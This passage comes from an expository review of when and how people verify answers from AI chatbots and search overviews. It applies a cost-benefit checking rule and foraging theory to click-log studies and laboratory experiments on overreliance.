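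At £0.30 a minute, the traveller should check the ferry and the opening day and leave the rest. The entry price is the claim most likely to be wrong, but an error there would cost too little to matter. Opening a page can change the ranking. If the museum's website lists its prices next to its opening hours, checking the price takes a few seconds and becomes worthwhile.

An early error can also spoil everything a user builds on it, which makes *L* larger than it looks. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. An agent that makes a mistake at the third step may have to redo all the later ones, but confirming every step is tedious. The paper's model places confirmations to minimise the expected time for the whole task, including the time to find and repair mistakes. When 48 people tried it, tasks took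 13.5% less time than with a single confirmation at the end, and 39 people preferred it. A chat user who plans a week around an early answer faces the same problem, but usually has to decide alone when to check.

Ranking claims works only if the user can tell which ones are risky. The possible loss is often obvious, since most people know that missing the last ferry is worse than overpaying by £2. The chance of error is harder to judge. Suppose a long report contains 50 claims, one of which is false on average, and an error in any of them would cost £20. If all the claims look equally trustworthy, each has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a two-minute check costs £0.60 but prevents an expected loss of only £0.32. The user should therefore check nothing and accept an expected loss of £20.

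Now suppose the user can pick out ten risky claims that include any false one. Each has a 10% chance of being wrong, so checking it averts an expected loss of £1.60. Checking all ten costs £6 and averts an expected loss of £16. The whole gain comes from knowing which claims to check, either from the user's own expertise or from a warning by the system, because the report's accuracy and the time each check takes haven't changed.

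### Chat as a place to forage

On the web, people get much of this knowledge from information scent. In *Revisiting Human Information Foraging*, Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour (2024) asked what happens to that scent in a chatbot. Their paper is a thought experiment about two people who want to learn about mutual funds. Webby uses a search engine, compares titles, snippets and site reputations, and moves from page to page. Chad asks ChatGPT, gets one coherent explanation, and asks follow-up questions until he feels he understands.

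Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour describe Webby's environment as many patches and Chad's as one long patch that grows with every question. Chad sees no alternatives beside the answer, so he can't tell whether a better one exists or what he gives up by staying. He also has no links to compare before he reads. They suggest that trust plays the role of scent for him. Chad uses the chatbot's reputation and his own past experience to guess how useful and accurate the next reply will be, then checks the reply for signs of problems. The effort he puts into judging its accuracy depends on his trust and on how serious a mistake would be.

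They present their five sets of hypotheses as preliminary and untested, and part of their model is out of date because many chatbots now search the web and show links, so Chad can visit other patches. The suggestion about trust is the most useful part, but trust guides a user less precisely than scent does. Scent differs from one link to the next, so Webby can use it to choose between pages. Chad's trust in a chatbot applies to everything it writes, so it can help him decide how often to check its answers, but not which ones are wrong.

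A reader can tell little from the prose about whether an AI answer is right, because a language model writes false sentences as fluently as true ones. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) makes this point about scientific papers: "Plausibility is what generation produces; reliability is what verification has to check." A careless web page, by contrast, often has other signs of carelessness, such as clumsy prose or an obscure publisher.

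Chat still provides some scent. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), blind people who needed technical help found accessibility forums hard to search because the cues were weak and the threads badly organised. They often started with AI tools, which gave them a stronger scent and took less effort, and then switched between the tools and the forums. From the scent, they could tell that an answer was relevant, but not that it was right.

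*Conversations over Clicks* (2025) shows that a strong scent can lead to something that doesn't exist. One of its authors used a chatbot to learn about an unfamiliar subject and found new terms especially tempting as leads when they appeared in an otherwise familiar context. Two such leads proved valuable. A third looked just as promising but was AI-generated nonsense that no outside source could confirm. One person's experience can't show how often this happens.

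### The next question and the missing feedback

Chat may also raise the value of the user's time. By the marginal value theorem, people should leave a patch sooner when they can reach the next one quickly. A chat user can type a follow-up in a few seconds and get another page of tailored text. A user who spends two minutes checking gives up the further answers they could have read in that time. If that raises the value of a minute from £0.30 to £0.50, the traveller in the museum example should stop checking, even though the answer is as likely to be wrong as before.

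This effect is less certain than it sounds, because Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour suggest that asking a chatbot takes more effort than searching, since the user has to turn a vague interest into a clear question. A first prompt may well take longer to write than a few keywords, but a follow-up such as "put that more simply" takes almost no time. Checking depends on how much the user expects to gain per minute from continuing the conversation, so the effect should be strongest in the middle of a conversation that is going well.

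The most serious difference may be the lack of feedback. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, models how people learn whether to rely on an AI assistant. In this model people are less likely to check when they think the assistant is reliable or when a check takes more effort, and more likely to check when they are confident in their own judgement. The perceived reliability is

(*κρ*₀ + *m*) / (*κ* + *n*)

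where *ρ*₀ is the reliability the person was told to expect, *n* is the number of answers seen so far, *m* is the number that proved right, and *κ* is the number of answers that the initial expectation is worth.

Trattner's model is for training exercises in which people receive a correct explanation after every claim. Chat users don't, and combining the formula with the checking rule shows how this can keep them from checking again once they stop. Suppose the traveller expects a chatbot to be right 90% of the time and gives this expectation the weight of ten answers. The traveller starts by checking everything, because a 10% chance of error is above the 3.75% threshold. After 17 checks without finding an error, the perceived chance of error has fallen to 1/27, or 3.7%, and the traveller stops checking.

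If the chatbot really is wrong 10% of the time and each check catches 80% of errors, about one traveller in four will reach this point by luck. Because they no longer check, they see no errors and have no reason to start checking again. Someone who begins with too much trust may therefore never learn how reliable the chatbot is, while someone who begins with too little will learn it because they keep checking.

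People discover some errors without checking. A traveller who arrives at a closed museum learns that the answer was wrong, but a student who puts the wrong opening date in an essay may never find out. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* lists slow feedback and scarce expertise among the things that raise the cost of verification. A chatbot's record on restaurants and opening hours, where mistakes show up quickly, is therefore a risky guide to its reliability on history or health.

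### Information farming

Azzopardi, who applied production theory to search, now doubts that foraging is the best comparison for how people use AI. *Information Farming* (Azzopardi and Roegiest, 2026) compares the arrival of generative AI to the Neolithic Revolution, when people began to grow food instead of gathering it. In this analogy, a prompt is a seed, the AI system is a plot, and the user grows an answer over several rounds before harvesting it. Users spend most of their effort shaping the text instead of moving between sources. They can also reuse a good prompt, so their work on one task can help with the next, while a forager has to start over each time.

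In this scheme, checking corresponds to weeding, the removal of invented references, inaccuracies and bias. Azzopardi and Roegiest expect weeding to take much more effort than pruning, the removal of unwanted material. A user can easily see that an answer is too long, but has to find a false sentence before removing it. This fits the checking rule well, since most of the effort of a check goes into searching.

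Their own example shows how hard it can be to weed out false claims in an AI answer. A user asks for a list of laws about information retrieval, then tells the system that it has the mathematics of Bradford's law wrong and supplies the correct ratio. Only someone who already knew the ratio could do that. Gardeners can usually recognise a weed by sight, but a false claim in an AI answer may look just like a true one.

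The paper contains no formal model or new data, so it can't be used to calculate how much weeding a user should do. Azzopardi and Roegiest hypothesise that farming will increasingly replace foraging, but they also describe the two as complementary. Checking requires both, because a user who asks the system to weed its own output still has to forage elsewhere for independent evidence.

### A simulated user with limited effort

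*PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) applies similar ideas in a computer simulation. The simulated user reads a list of answers, some by people and some by ChatGPT, and accepts, verifies or discards each one. The decision depends on the stakes of the subject, the user's trust in that kind of source and how much effort the user has left. Each check uses up some of that effort, which partly recovers between sessions. A check catches a false answer 80% of the time, the same figure as in the museum example.

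The checking rule treats the value of a minute as fixed, but a tired user may find the tenth check of the day much harder than the first. With the budget, a simulated user that runs out of effort accepts answers it would otherwise have checked. If real users behave this way, they should check less as a session goes on and more again after a break.

Zerhoudi ran 200 simulated users through 50 sessions of ten answers each, using real questions and answers from a public collection. The table compares three versions. "Regret" is essentially the share of answers that were false and that the user accepted. The table gives it for medicine and finance only.

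| Version | Answers checked | Regret in medicine and finance |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 17.1% |
| Checks within an effort budget | 34.5% | 12.2% |
| Checks with unlimited effort | 70.2% | 5.1% |

In the table, regret falls by 4.9 percentage points in the version with a budget and by 12 with unlimited effort. The budgeted user therefore gets about 41% of the benefit with about half the checking, whereas Zerhoudi puts the share at 94%. At 41%, the simulation provides no sign that scarce effort goes to the answers where it would do most good.

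Checking reduced regret in medicine and finance but made no difference on casual questions from Reddit. This pattern follows from the stakes Zerhoudi set, which were 0.95 for medicine and 0.20 for the Reddit questions. It shows that the program works as intended, but it isn't evidence that people behave the same way.

The simulation's treatment of feedback is a bigger problem. A simulated user who accepts an answer without checking it still receives a weak signal about whether the answer was true, with 0.3 times the weight of the signal from a checked answer. As a result, the version that never checks ends up with more accurate trust than the version that does, with an average error of 0.121 against 0.162. In ordinary chat, someone who never checks would have to learn from whatever mistakes happened to surface. The simulation usefully shows how effort limits checking, but it makes learning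 how much to trust an AI system look much easier than it is.

### Predictions and rival explanations

The checking rule and the foraging models lead to five predictions about what people will do:

1. They will check more when an error would cost them more.
2. They will check more when a check takes less time or effort.
3. They will check more when the answer seems doubtful.
4. They will check less when they can ask the next question quickly.
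5. They will usually stop at the first source that agrees with the answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues had already made similar predictions about rewards and effort. Such predictions are easy to meet because satisficing or habit could also explain some of them. A satisficer might accept an answer that sounds right or has one source behind it, and someone acting out of habit might always open a link or never open one. The table shows what each account implies.

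| Change | Weighing costs and benefits | Satisficing | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes | More checks, and more sources per check | More checks only if the user raises the standard | No change |
| Cheaper checks | More checks straight away | Little change if the answer already seems good enough | No change until the habit shifts |
| A doubtful answer | More checks, mainly when the stakes are high | More checks, even at low stakes | No change |
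| A quicker next question | Fewer checks | No change | No change |
| A source that agrees | Stop if the stakes are low, continue if they are high | Stop | Stop after the usual number of sources |

The accounts differ most clearly when more than one factor changes. Because the checking rule multiplies *p*, *d* and *L*, raising the stakes should have little effect when the user is sure that the answer is right or expects the source to be useless. But a satisficer who doubts an answer will look for support even if nothing is at stake. The accounts also differ on when a user will check a second source. Both a satisficer and a careful calculator may stop after one source when £20 is at stake, but only the calculator will reliably check a second when the stakes rise to £2,000.

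The order of the sources can also help show whether people satisfice or weigh the time a check takes against its benefit. Someone who weighs the two should open the source with the best chance of exposing an error per minute, wherever it appears in the list. A satisficer who reads from the top will accept the first source that agrees with the AI answer. If moving a weak source to the top makes people stop there, that is evidence for satisficing.

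The best reason to take habit seriously is an experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). It paid 199 people £12.50 an hour, plus an accuracy bonus of £0.10 a question, to answer six questions with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time. Even a participant who knew the error rate, and whose checks caught 80% of errors, would have gained an average of only £0.04 per check, which is what they earned in about 12 seconds. The rule therefore predicts almost no checking, yet some participants checked every answer and others checked none.

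The cost-benefit account could still hold if *L* was much more than £0.10 because the participants cared about being right or wanted to please the researchers. But if *L* is chosen afterwards, the rule can be made to fit almost any result. Lasting differences between people don't prove that checking is a habit either. Someone who always checks may value accuracy more, have more time or trust chatbots less.

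Measuring trust can partly separate these explanations, since people who trust a chatbot more should expect fewer errors and check less. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found almost no correlation (0.01) between their trust and how often they said they checked. This fits the idea that checking is routine, but the survey used only one question for each measure, so it could easily have missed a weak relationship. A stronger test would follow the same people as the stakes, or the time a check takes, varied.

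## What browsing records and field experiments show

Browsing records show what people do with AI answers when no researcher has set them a task, and the records cover far more searches than a laboratory study could. Researchers can start by counting clicks on cited pages, since someone who clicks may be checking the answer. However, the records don't show why someone clicked or how much an error would have mattered to them.

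### A month of Google searches

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used an app to track the browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025. The participants visited Google search pages 91,121 times and entered 68,879 distinct queries. In April the researchers ran the queries again, saved the first page of results for each, and found an AI Overview on about 18% of those pages. They counted a click when the next address a person had visited matched a link on the saved page.

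| Next action | Pages with an overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a source cited in the overview | 1% | – |
| Opened another search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

After the remaining visits, people went to another Google page or to a site that was not among the saved links. A session counted as ended when the person left the browser for at least five seconds, so switching to another app to check an answer would also count as ending the session.

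Google tends to show overviews for longer queries and for questions, and people might click differently on those searches even without an overview. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, therefore fitted a statistical model to the Pew data. It controlled for query length, whether the query began with a question word, whether it had both a noun and a verb, and how often each person tended to click. The differences remained. For very short queries, the odds of a click were about half as high when the page had an overview. The estimates imply a smaller reduction in the odds for longer queries, about a fifth for a ten-word question with a noun and a verb, but some of the estimates behind that figure are imprecise.

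Clicking varied much more between individuals than between the two kinds of page. In the same model, someone one standard deviation above the average had about five times the average person's odds of clicking. Habit could explain part of this difference, but so could differences in what people were searching for.

The Pew data are observational, and the analysis controls only for the wording of a query. Google may show overviews mostly for searches that people can answer at a glance, and users would have clicked less on those even without an overview. The researchers also saved the results pages between one and nearly seven weeks after the searches, and by then some overviews would have appeared, changed or disappeared. Random mislabelling of this kind would make the two groups look more alike, so it can't explain the gap. But a click counted only if the link was still on the page in April,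 so the true click rates were probably higher for both kinds of page.

The 1% figure could be too low or too high. The researchers saved only the first three sources in each overview, so they missed clicks on any others. But when a page appeared both in the overview and in the ordinary results, they credited the click to the overview. Google said the study used a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

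### Hiding the overview

An experiment can show whether AI Overviews themselves reduce clicks. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) wrote a Chrome extension and recruited 1,065 US desktop users through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each took part for two weeks between January 7 and February 10, 2026. The extension randomly assigned them to three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. The remaining 295 went to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, whenever they searched.

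Hardly anyone noticed that the overviews were missing. More than 95% of people in the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

The revised version of *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that overviews reduced clicks on unpaid links by 39.8% and increased zero-click searches, in which the user opens none of the results, by 34.5%. PPC Land gives the underlying figures from this June revision. Google produced an overview for about 41% of the 68,089 searches in the first two groups. In those searches, people clicked 0.37 times on average when they could see the overview and 0.62 times when the extension hid it. Zero-click searches made up 73% of searches with the overview visible and 54% with it hidden. The April draft reported slightly smaller effects, 38% and 33%.

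The two groups clicked about equally often when Google had no overview to show, which is strong evidence that the overviews caused the difference. The groups also made about the same number of searches. Agarwal and Sen told Seufert in a podcast interview, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that after the two weeks they swapped the conditions for people who had kept the extension, and that clicks were again higher when the overviews were hidden.

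These results count against a fixed habit of opening pages, because people with that habit would have kept opening them whether or not they saw an overview. The results could still reflect a habit of using whatever comes first on the page. In the April draft, hiding an overview at the top of the page raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, and the first ordinary result gained the most. Hiding an overview lower down made almost no difference (0.68 against 0.69). A satisficer who reads from the top and stops at the first adequate answer would behave the same way. But Google chose where to put each overview, so the searches with a lower overview may have differed in kind from those with one at the top.

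The draft also compared people by their attitudes to AI before the experiment. Those who felt comfortable with AI tools made 0.14 fewer clicks per search than others when they could see an overview, but clicked about as often when they couldn't. This suggests they relied more on the overview, since a general reluctance to open pages would have reduced their clicks with or without one. People who said they trusted AI information showed a similar but weaker pattern, which could be due to chance.

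Overviews clearly affected informational searches, which made up 71% of the total. Their effects on searches for a particular website and on searches related to buying something were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

#### The clicks that disappeared

Google has argued that the remaining clicks are better ones. Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that people may be satisfied with a quick answer to a question such as "when is the next full moon", but click through when they want to learn more. Reid also said that Google was sending websites slightly more "quality clicks" than a year earlier, meaning visits that don't end with a quick return to Google.

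According to PPC Land, the June revision tested the idea by comparing how often people used the back button to return to the results, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything on the page, and how long they stayed. None of these differed meaningfully between the groups. The extra visits made up about 40% of the clicks in searches where the extension hid an overview, but less than a fifth of all the group's clicks. Had most of the extra visits been pointless, the averages should have shown it if the comparison covered only searches with a hidden overview, but the effect would have been easier to miss if it covered every search.

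Few of the remaining clicks went to the overview's own sources. Agarwal and Sen put these at about 8% of all clicks. That is about three clicks for every 100 pages with an overview if the 8% covers only clicks on those pages, or about ten if it covers clicks from every search. Either figure is higher than Pew's 1%, but still low for links meant to let readers check the answer.

#### Satisfaction and AI Mode

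At the end of the experiment, people rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Average ratings were around 4 out of 5 whether or not people had seen overviews. Agarwal told Seufert that overviews may still have made searching slightly more convenient in ways people no longer remembered after two weeks.

The survey did find a large difference, with ratings in the AI Mode group 0.87 to 1.15 points lower than in the control group. People in the AI Mode group clicked 0.36 times per search, against 0.53 for all searches in the control group, even though the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search. But many people removed the extension or installed another one to get the ordinary results back. Those who stayed probably disliked AI Mode less than those who left, so the real drop in satisfaction may have been larger, and we can't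 infer from their clicks how AI Mode would affect the average user.

### Readers of The Washington Post

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses records from a larger experiment, in which the AI answers and the ordinary results both came from The Washington Post's archive. The records cover 37,561 readers who used the newspaper's own search between October 1 and November 7, 2024. The newspaper showed 26,639 of them a normal list of articles, and the other 10,922 the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. The table shows what readers did immediately after a search.

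| Next action | Results only | AI answer and results |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an ordinary result | 52.9% | 32.1% |
| Opened a cited article | – | 14.3% |
| Searched again | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| Browsed elsewhere on the site | 15.5% | 10.8% |
| Ended the session | 21.1% | 21.3% |

Readers opened cited articles far more often than in Pew's records, but they weren't necessarily checking more. They had come to a newspaper's website, presumably to read its articles, and the citations gave them another list to choose from. The 14.3% may also be too high, because Lee and colleagues counted an article as cited if an AI answer had listed it earlier in the session, even if the reader opened it from the ordinary results.

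With an AI answer on the page, readers opened 19% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so each reader opened about 5% more articles overall. The patch model can explain this. An AI answer puts much of the useful information at the top of the page, so the page's yield falls sooner and the reader moves on to the next search. Agarwal and Sen found no such increase in searching on Google, so the pattern may depend on the setting.

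A second search could also be a check on the first answer, or a sign that the answer didn't help. The records include the queries, but Lee and colleagues did not sort follow-up searches by purpose.

In the newspaper experiment, AI answers made no difference to how often readers ended their session, whereas in the Pew data, sessions ended much more often on pages with an AI overview. The settings are too different for one result to overturn the other, but the experiment shows that people don't always stop when they get an AI answer. The gap in the Pew data may partly reflect the kinds of questions that trigger an overview.

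The experiment has some weaknesses. The newspaper reported that it assigned readers to groups by browser cookie at their first search, but it did not disclose the code, the assignment records or the intended split. The share of readers who got AI answers also varied from day to day, and the two groups differed slightly before their first search. Adjusting for those differences barely changed the effect on the number of searches, but the adjustment can't account for differences the newspaper didn't record.

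### What clicks can show about checking

Pew's 1% includes visits that had nothing to do with checking the answer. A traveller who asks Google for the last ferry back and then opens the operator's timetable may doubt the overview, or may want to buy a ticket. Someone who asks about running shoes and opens a cited review is probably looking for something to read. Lee and colleagues likewise note that readers in their own data may have clicked to verify an answer, to get more detail or to fill a gap.

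A click isn't necessarily a useful check either. Opening the Facebook page in the Marley example would still have counted as a click.

The records also miss many checks. In Pew's data, someone who went straight to a trusted website to check an answer would usually count as having left Google, and someone who asked a friend would probably count as having ended the session. Users can also check an answer without leaving the results page. For example, the headline below Google's answer about Hulk Hogan showed that the answer was wrong.

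Eye-tracking data show how much people look at without clicking. *AllSERP* (Edmonds, 2026) analysed 2,776 searches on real Google pages. People looked at 44% of the "People Also Ask" boxes, which list related questions, but clicked on them only twice in the whole collection. The analysis doesn't cover AI Overviews, so it can't show how often people read the names of an overview's sources. If they often do, click records will miss one of the easiest ways to check an answer.

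#### Good abandonment

A search without a click may also have succeeded. Search engineers call this good abandonment. For example, someone who wants to know the date of the next full moon can read it on the results page and leave.

In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft, studied how to tell good abandonment from bad. Trained judges used video recordings of search sessions to decide whether each of 6,904 queries had succeeded. They judged that 53.2% of the 1,895 queries without a click had succeeded and that 6.5% of the 5,009 queries with a click had failed. The researchers deliberately oversampled the kinds of sessions that are hardest to interpret, so these percentages don't describe searches in general.

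The team then trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from users' behaviour. It treats a search without a click as a probable success if the user spent time on the results page, didn't scroll far and didn't struggle to reword the query. Among searches without a click, its balanced accuracy was 68%, where guessing would give 50%. The model can help compare two versions of a search engine, but it is often wrong about a single search.

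Counting clicks alone could lead a company to the wrong decision. In one Microsoft experiment, a new ranking method increased clicks but reduced the number of searches that a model classed as good abandonment, meaning the user left satisfied without clicking. The method looked like a clear improvement when measured by clicks, but a newer measure that also counted good abandonment showed no significant gain overall. The team investigated further before deciding whether to release the ranking method.

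The judges assessed success from what users did, not from whether the answer was right, which is a problem for research on checking. Good abandonment can show that a user seemed satisfied, but a user who believes a confidently stated false answer may leave in the same way as one who has read a true answer.

### Satisfied, or stopped too soon

Some of the evidence suggests that overviews save people work. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people who saw them clicked far less but were just as satisfied. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes two randomised experiments in which AI search tools halved the time people spent on a task. When the AI model was correct, people were about as accurate as with traditional search. But this accuracy result excludes wrong answers, for which checking matters most. Satisfaction ratings can also miss these errors, because people who don't know that an answer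 is wrong have no reason to rate it lower.

The experiment measures how often an overview replaces a visit to a website, so the drop in clicks doesn't show that people checked less, either. When the extension hid an overview, the user had no AI answer to check, so most of the extra clicks were probably attempts to find an answer. Clicks made with the overview on the page are more relevant to checking. People opened no result in 73% of those searches, so at most 27% included a check made by opening a result.

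People opened few pages even without an overview. Among searches with at least one click, the June figures work out to about 1.4 clicks per search with an overview and 1.3 without one, so most of these searches led to a single page. This fits the prediction that people usually stop at the first source that seems to settle the question. Many users without an overview would therefore have relied on one website, which might have been wrong. A fair test of whether overviews make people stop too soon would compare the accuracy of the overview with that of the page it replaced. Neither the Google click studies nor the newspaper experiment recorded whether users got the right answer.

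The checking rule can give a rough estimate of whether users gain by skipping visits. The share of zero-click searches was 19 percentage points higher with overviews, so for every 100 searches with an overview, about 19 people skip a visit they would otherwise have made. If 9% of overviews are wrong, as in Oumi's test, fewer than two of those people get a wrong answer. Suppose each visit would have taken a minute worth £0.30, and a page would have exposed 80% of the errors. Skipping the visits then saves £5.70 worth of time and leaves about 1.4 errors uncaught, so users gain on average if an error costs less than about £4.

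On these assumptions, people are right to accept the overview's date for the next full moon, but they should open a page before making a £20 trip to a museum. The calculation treats errors as equally likely whether or not people click, and it does not account for answers that are true but leave out something important.

The cost-benefit account predicts that people skip these visits mainly when little depends on the answer. Agarwal and Sen's split between informational and other searches can't be used to test this, because questions about the full moon and about a drug dose are both informational.

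## Laboratory experiments on when people check and what they catch

Experiments can fill some of the gaps in browsing records, because researchers can make the AI system give wrong answers on purpose, set the reward for a right answer and see what people do. The drawback is that participants answer questions they would never have asked, usually for a few dollars.

### Six questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time

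Yazan and colleagues recorded checking in more detail than earlier experiments, which had often just asked people whether they had looked anything up. Each of the 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong, arranged at random. One question was which country has the most forest per person. The right answer at the time was Suriname, and the chatbot's wrong answer was French Guiana, which has more forest per person but is a French territory.

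Participants had to wait ten seconds before moving on. They could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened Google's results without an AI summary, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the address of every page they opened.

| What participants did | Share who never did it | Average per question |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a page that wasn't an AI source | 32% | 1.71 pages |
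| Opened another AI source, such as a chatbot or an AI search summary | 59% | 0.63 pages |
| Sent the chatbot a message | 60% | 0.33 messages |

Of the participants, 82 used non-AI sources to check every question, 54 checked some, and 63 checked none. Opening Google's results page counted as visiting a non-AI source, so some of these checks may have been only a glance at the results. Participants rarely used the chatbot's own links, which accounted for 1% of the non-AI pages they opened.

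People were no more likely to visit a non-AI source when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.92), and the question's place in the sequence made no difference either. For someone whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation above average, the odds of a visit were about one-fifteenth as high as for someone with average trust. The odds were about 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in how hard people thought the question was for the chatbot.

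The timing of the measurements weakens the last two results. Participants rated the difficulty of each question after answering it, and their trust in chatbots at the end of the experiment. Someone who searched and found that the chatbot was wrong might then have called the question difficult and reported less trust. In that case, checking would have caused the doubt rather than resulted from it.

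The sample may also be unusual. Most people who began the survey quit when they learned about the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording them. The search button beside every answer was a further hint that they should check.

### Habit, or the same calculation six times

The simplest explanation for these results is habit. Almost three-quarters of the participants either always opened a non-AI page or never did, and differences between the questions explained none of the variation. The £0.10 bonus was too small to justify a check. It also may not have depended on accuracy, because the paper calls it a reward for accuracy in one place and a payment for each question answered in another.

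But someone who weighed costs and benefits perfectly could have behaved in the same way, because if one answer was worth checking, the others probably were too. The stakes were equal for all six questions, and each search took about the same time. The researchers had also edited the right and wrong answers to look alike, so participants couldn't tell which were wrong before checking.

Suppose a participant thinks there is a 25% chance that the chatbot is wrong and an 80% chance that a one-minute search would reveal the error. At the study's pay of £12.50 an hour, that minute is worth £0.21, so the search is worthwhile only if the participant would pay more than about £1.04 to avoid a wrong answer. Someone who would pay £2 should therefore check all six questions, while someone who would pay £0.50 should check none. A group with both kinds of people would produce two peaks like those in the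 data, even if nobody acted out of habit.

The finding that correctness didn't predict checking therefore doesn't count against either account. The effect of perceived difficulty fits the cost-benefit account better, because difficulty was one of the few things that could vary from question to question, but it is weak evidence because difficulty was measured late. People in the experiment differed greatly from one another, and each behaved consistently for about twenty minutes. To find out why, researchers would have to change the stakes or the effort for the same person and see whether that person's checking changed.

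### What the checks caught

When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened more pages to check it were no more likely to choose the right answer, whether or not the pages were AI sources.

The questions partly explain this. Yazan and colleagues chose topics on which online sources disagree, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading one in the search results. For example, the chatbot named Venezuela as the South American country with the most plant species after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but Wikipedia's page on the subject also ranked Venezuela higher, so a participant who opened it would have found support for the mistake. In the checking rule, *d* was therefore far below the 80% in the museum example.

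Yazan and colleagues think that many participants accepted a single source that agreed with the chatbot. Participants said that agreement between sources was their main reason for choosing an answer, but the extension recorded addresses, not what people read, so it can't show where they stopped. People may also have searched more when they struggled with a question, which would hide some of the benefit of searching.

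Across all the questions, visits to AI sources predicted accuracy, but visits to other pages did not. The paper suggests that a second AI system may be a good way to check the first, but its more detailed analyses give less support for this. People who used AI sources more often were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they used them more than usual, so they may have been better at this kind of question to begin with. The link with accuracy was also clear only when the chatbot was right, which suggests that using a second system reassured people about right answers more than it helped them catch wrong ones.

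Two other factors were linked to how well people judged answers but showed no clear link to how often they checked. People who knew terms such as "token" and "hallucination" checked no more often than others, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong. A warm chatbot, which used emojis and called every question amazing, had no measurable effect on checking, but it roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer.

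A search can even make people's judgments less accurate. In five experiments on false news by Aslett and colleagues (2024), which Yazan and colleagues summarise, searching online made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. The traveller in the earlier museum example made the opposite error, rejecting a right answer because of a bad source.

### Making a check easier or harder

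In 2022, Vasconcelos and colleagues directly varied the effort of checking. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The mazes came in three sizes, from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

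When the AI gave only a suggested answer, people accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones. Showing people the route drawn on the maze made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes but reduced overreliance in the hardest. The cost-benefit account predicts this, because following a drawn route takes much less effort than solving a large maze but about as much as solving a small one.

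The form of the explanation also mattered. Another group got the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace on the maze. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the route drawn, and did no better than people with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the system coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer, even though they earned no bonus for being right, so people evidently care about accuracy when checking takes only a glance.

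In a separate experiment, the team measured how many credits people would give up to avoid effort. Participants repeatedly chose between doing a maze with only the suggestion for 100 credits and doing one with an explanation for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions. The explanations people valued most were generally those that reduced overreliance.

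These experiments measured how often people accepted a wrong answer, which only partly reflects how often they checked. Someone may work hard on a large maze, get lost and accept the AI system's suggestion, so some of the extra overreliance on harder mazes could come from failed checks instead of skipped ones. A maze also contains everything needed to test the suggestion, but a user who doubts a date or a drug dose has to find evidence first, and that evidence may be wrong.

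### Changing what an error costs

In their fourth experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people $0.01 for each correct maze in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. All the mazes were of the hardest kind. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher, with or without a drawn route. If the AI system was wrong on a fifth of the mazes, checking perfectly would add an average of $0.10 per maze at the higher rate, equal to half a minute of basic pay. At the lower rate, it would add the equivalent of about half a second of basic pay.

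This is better evidence against a fixed habit than anything in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, because the same people changed their behaviour when the reward changed. But it doesn't rule out satisficing, since a higher bonus may have raised people's standard for a good enough answer.

Later experiments used language models. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked more than 3,000 people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. The researchers chose a model that nearly always got these details wrong. Participants with access to the model could choose whether to consult it, and all participants could answer that they didn't know. In the first experiment, people without the AI gave that answer to 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people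 who could consult it.

In three further experiments, some participants gained $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one. They asked for AI advice less often and got more answers right than participants with nothing at stake. The improvement also appeared when the AI's answer was shown automatically, so asking less often was not the only reason for it.

However, people with AI advice did worse than those without it. In the third of the five studies, participants with money at stake could decline a question without losing anything. Those with access to the AI answered 17% of the questions correctly, declined 2% and got the other 81% wrong, losing an average of 6.4 cents a question. Those without the AI lost an average of 1.3 cents.

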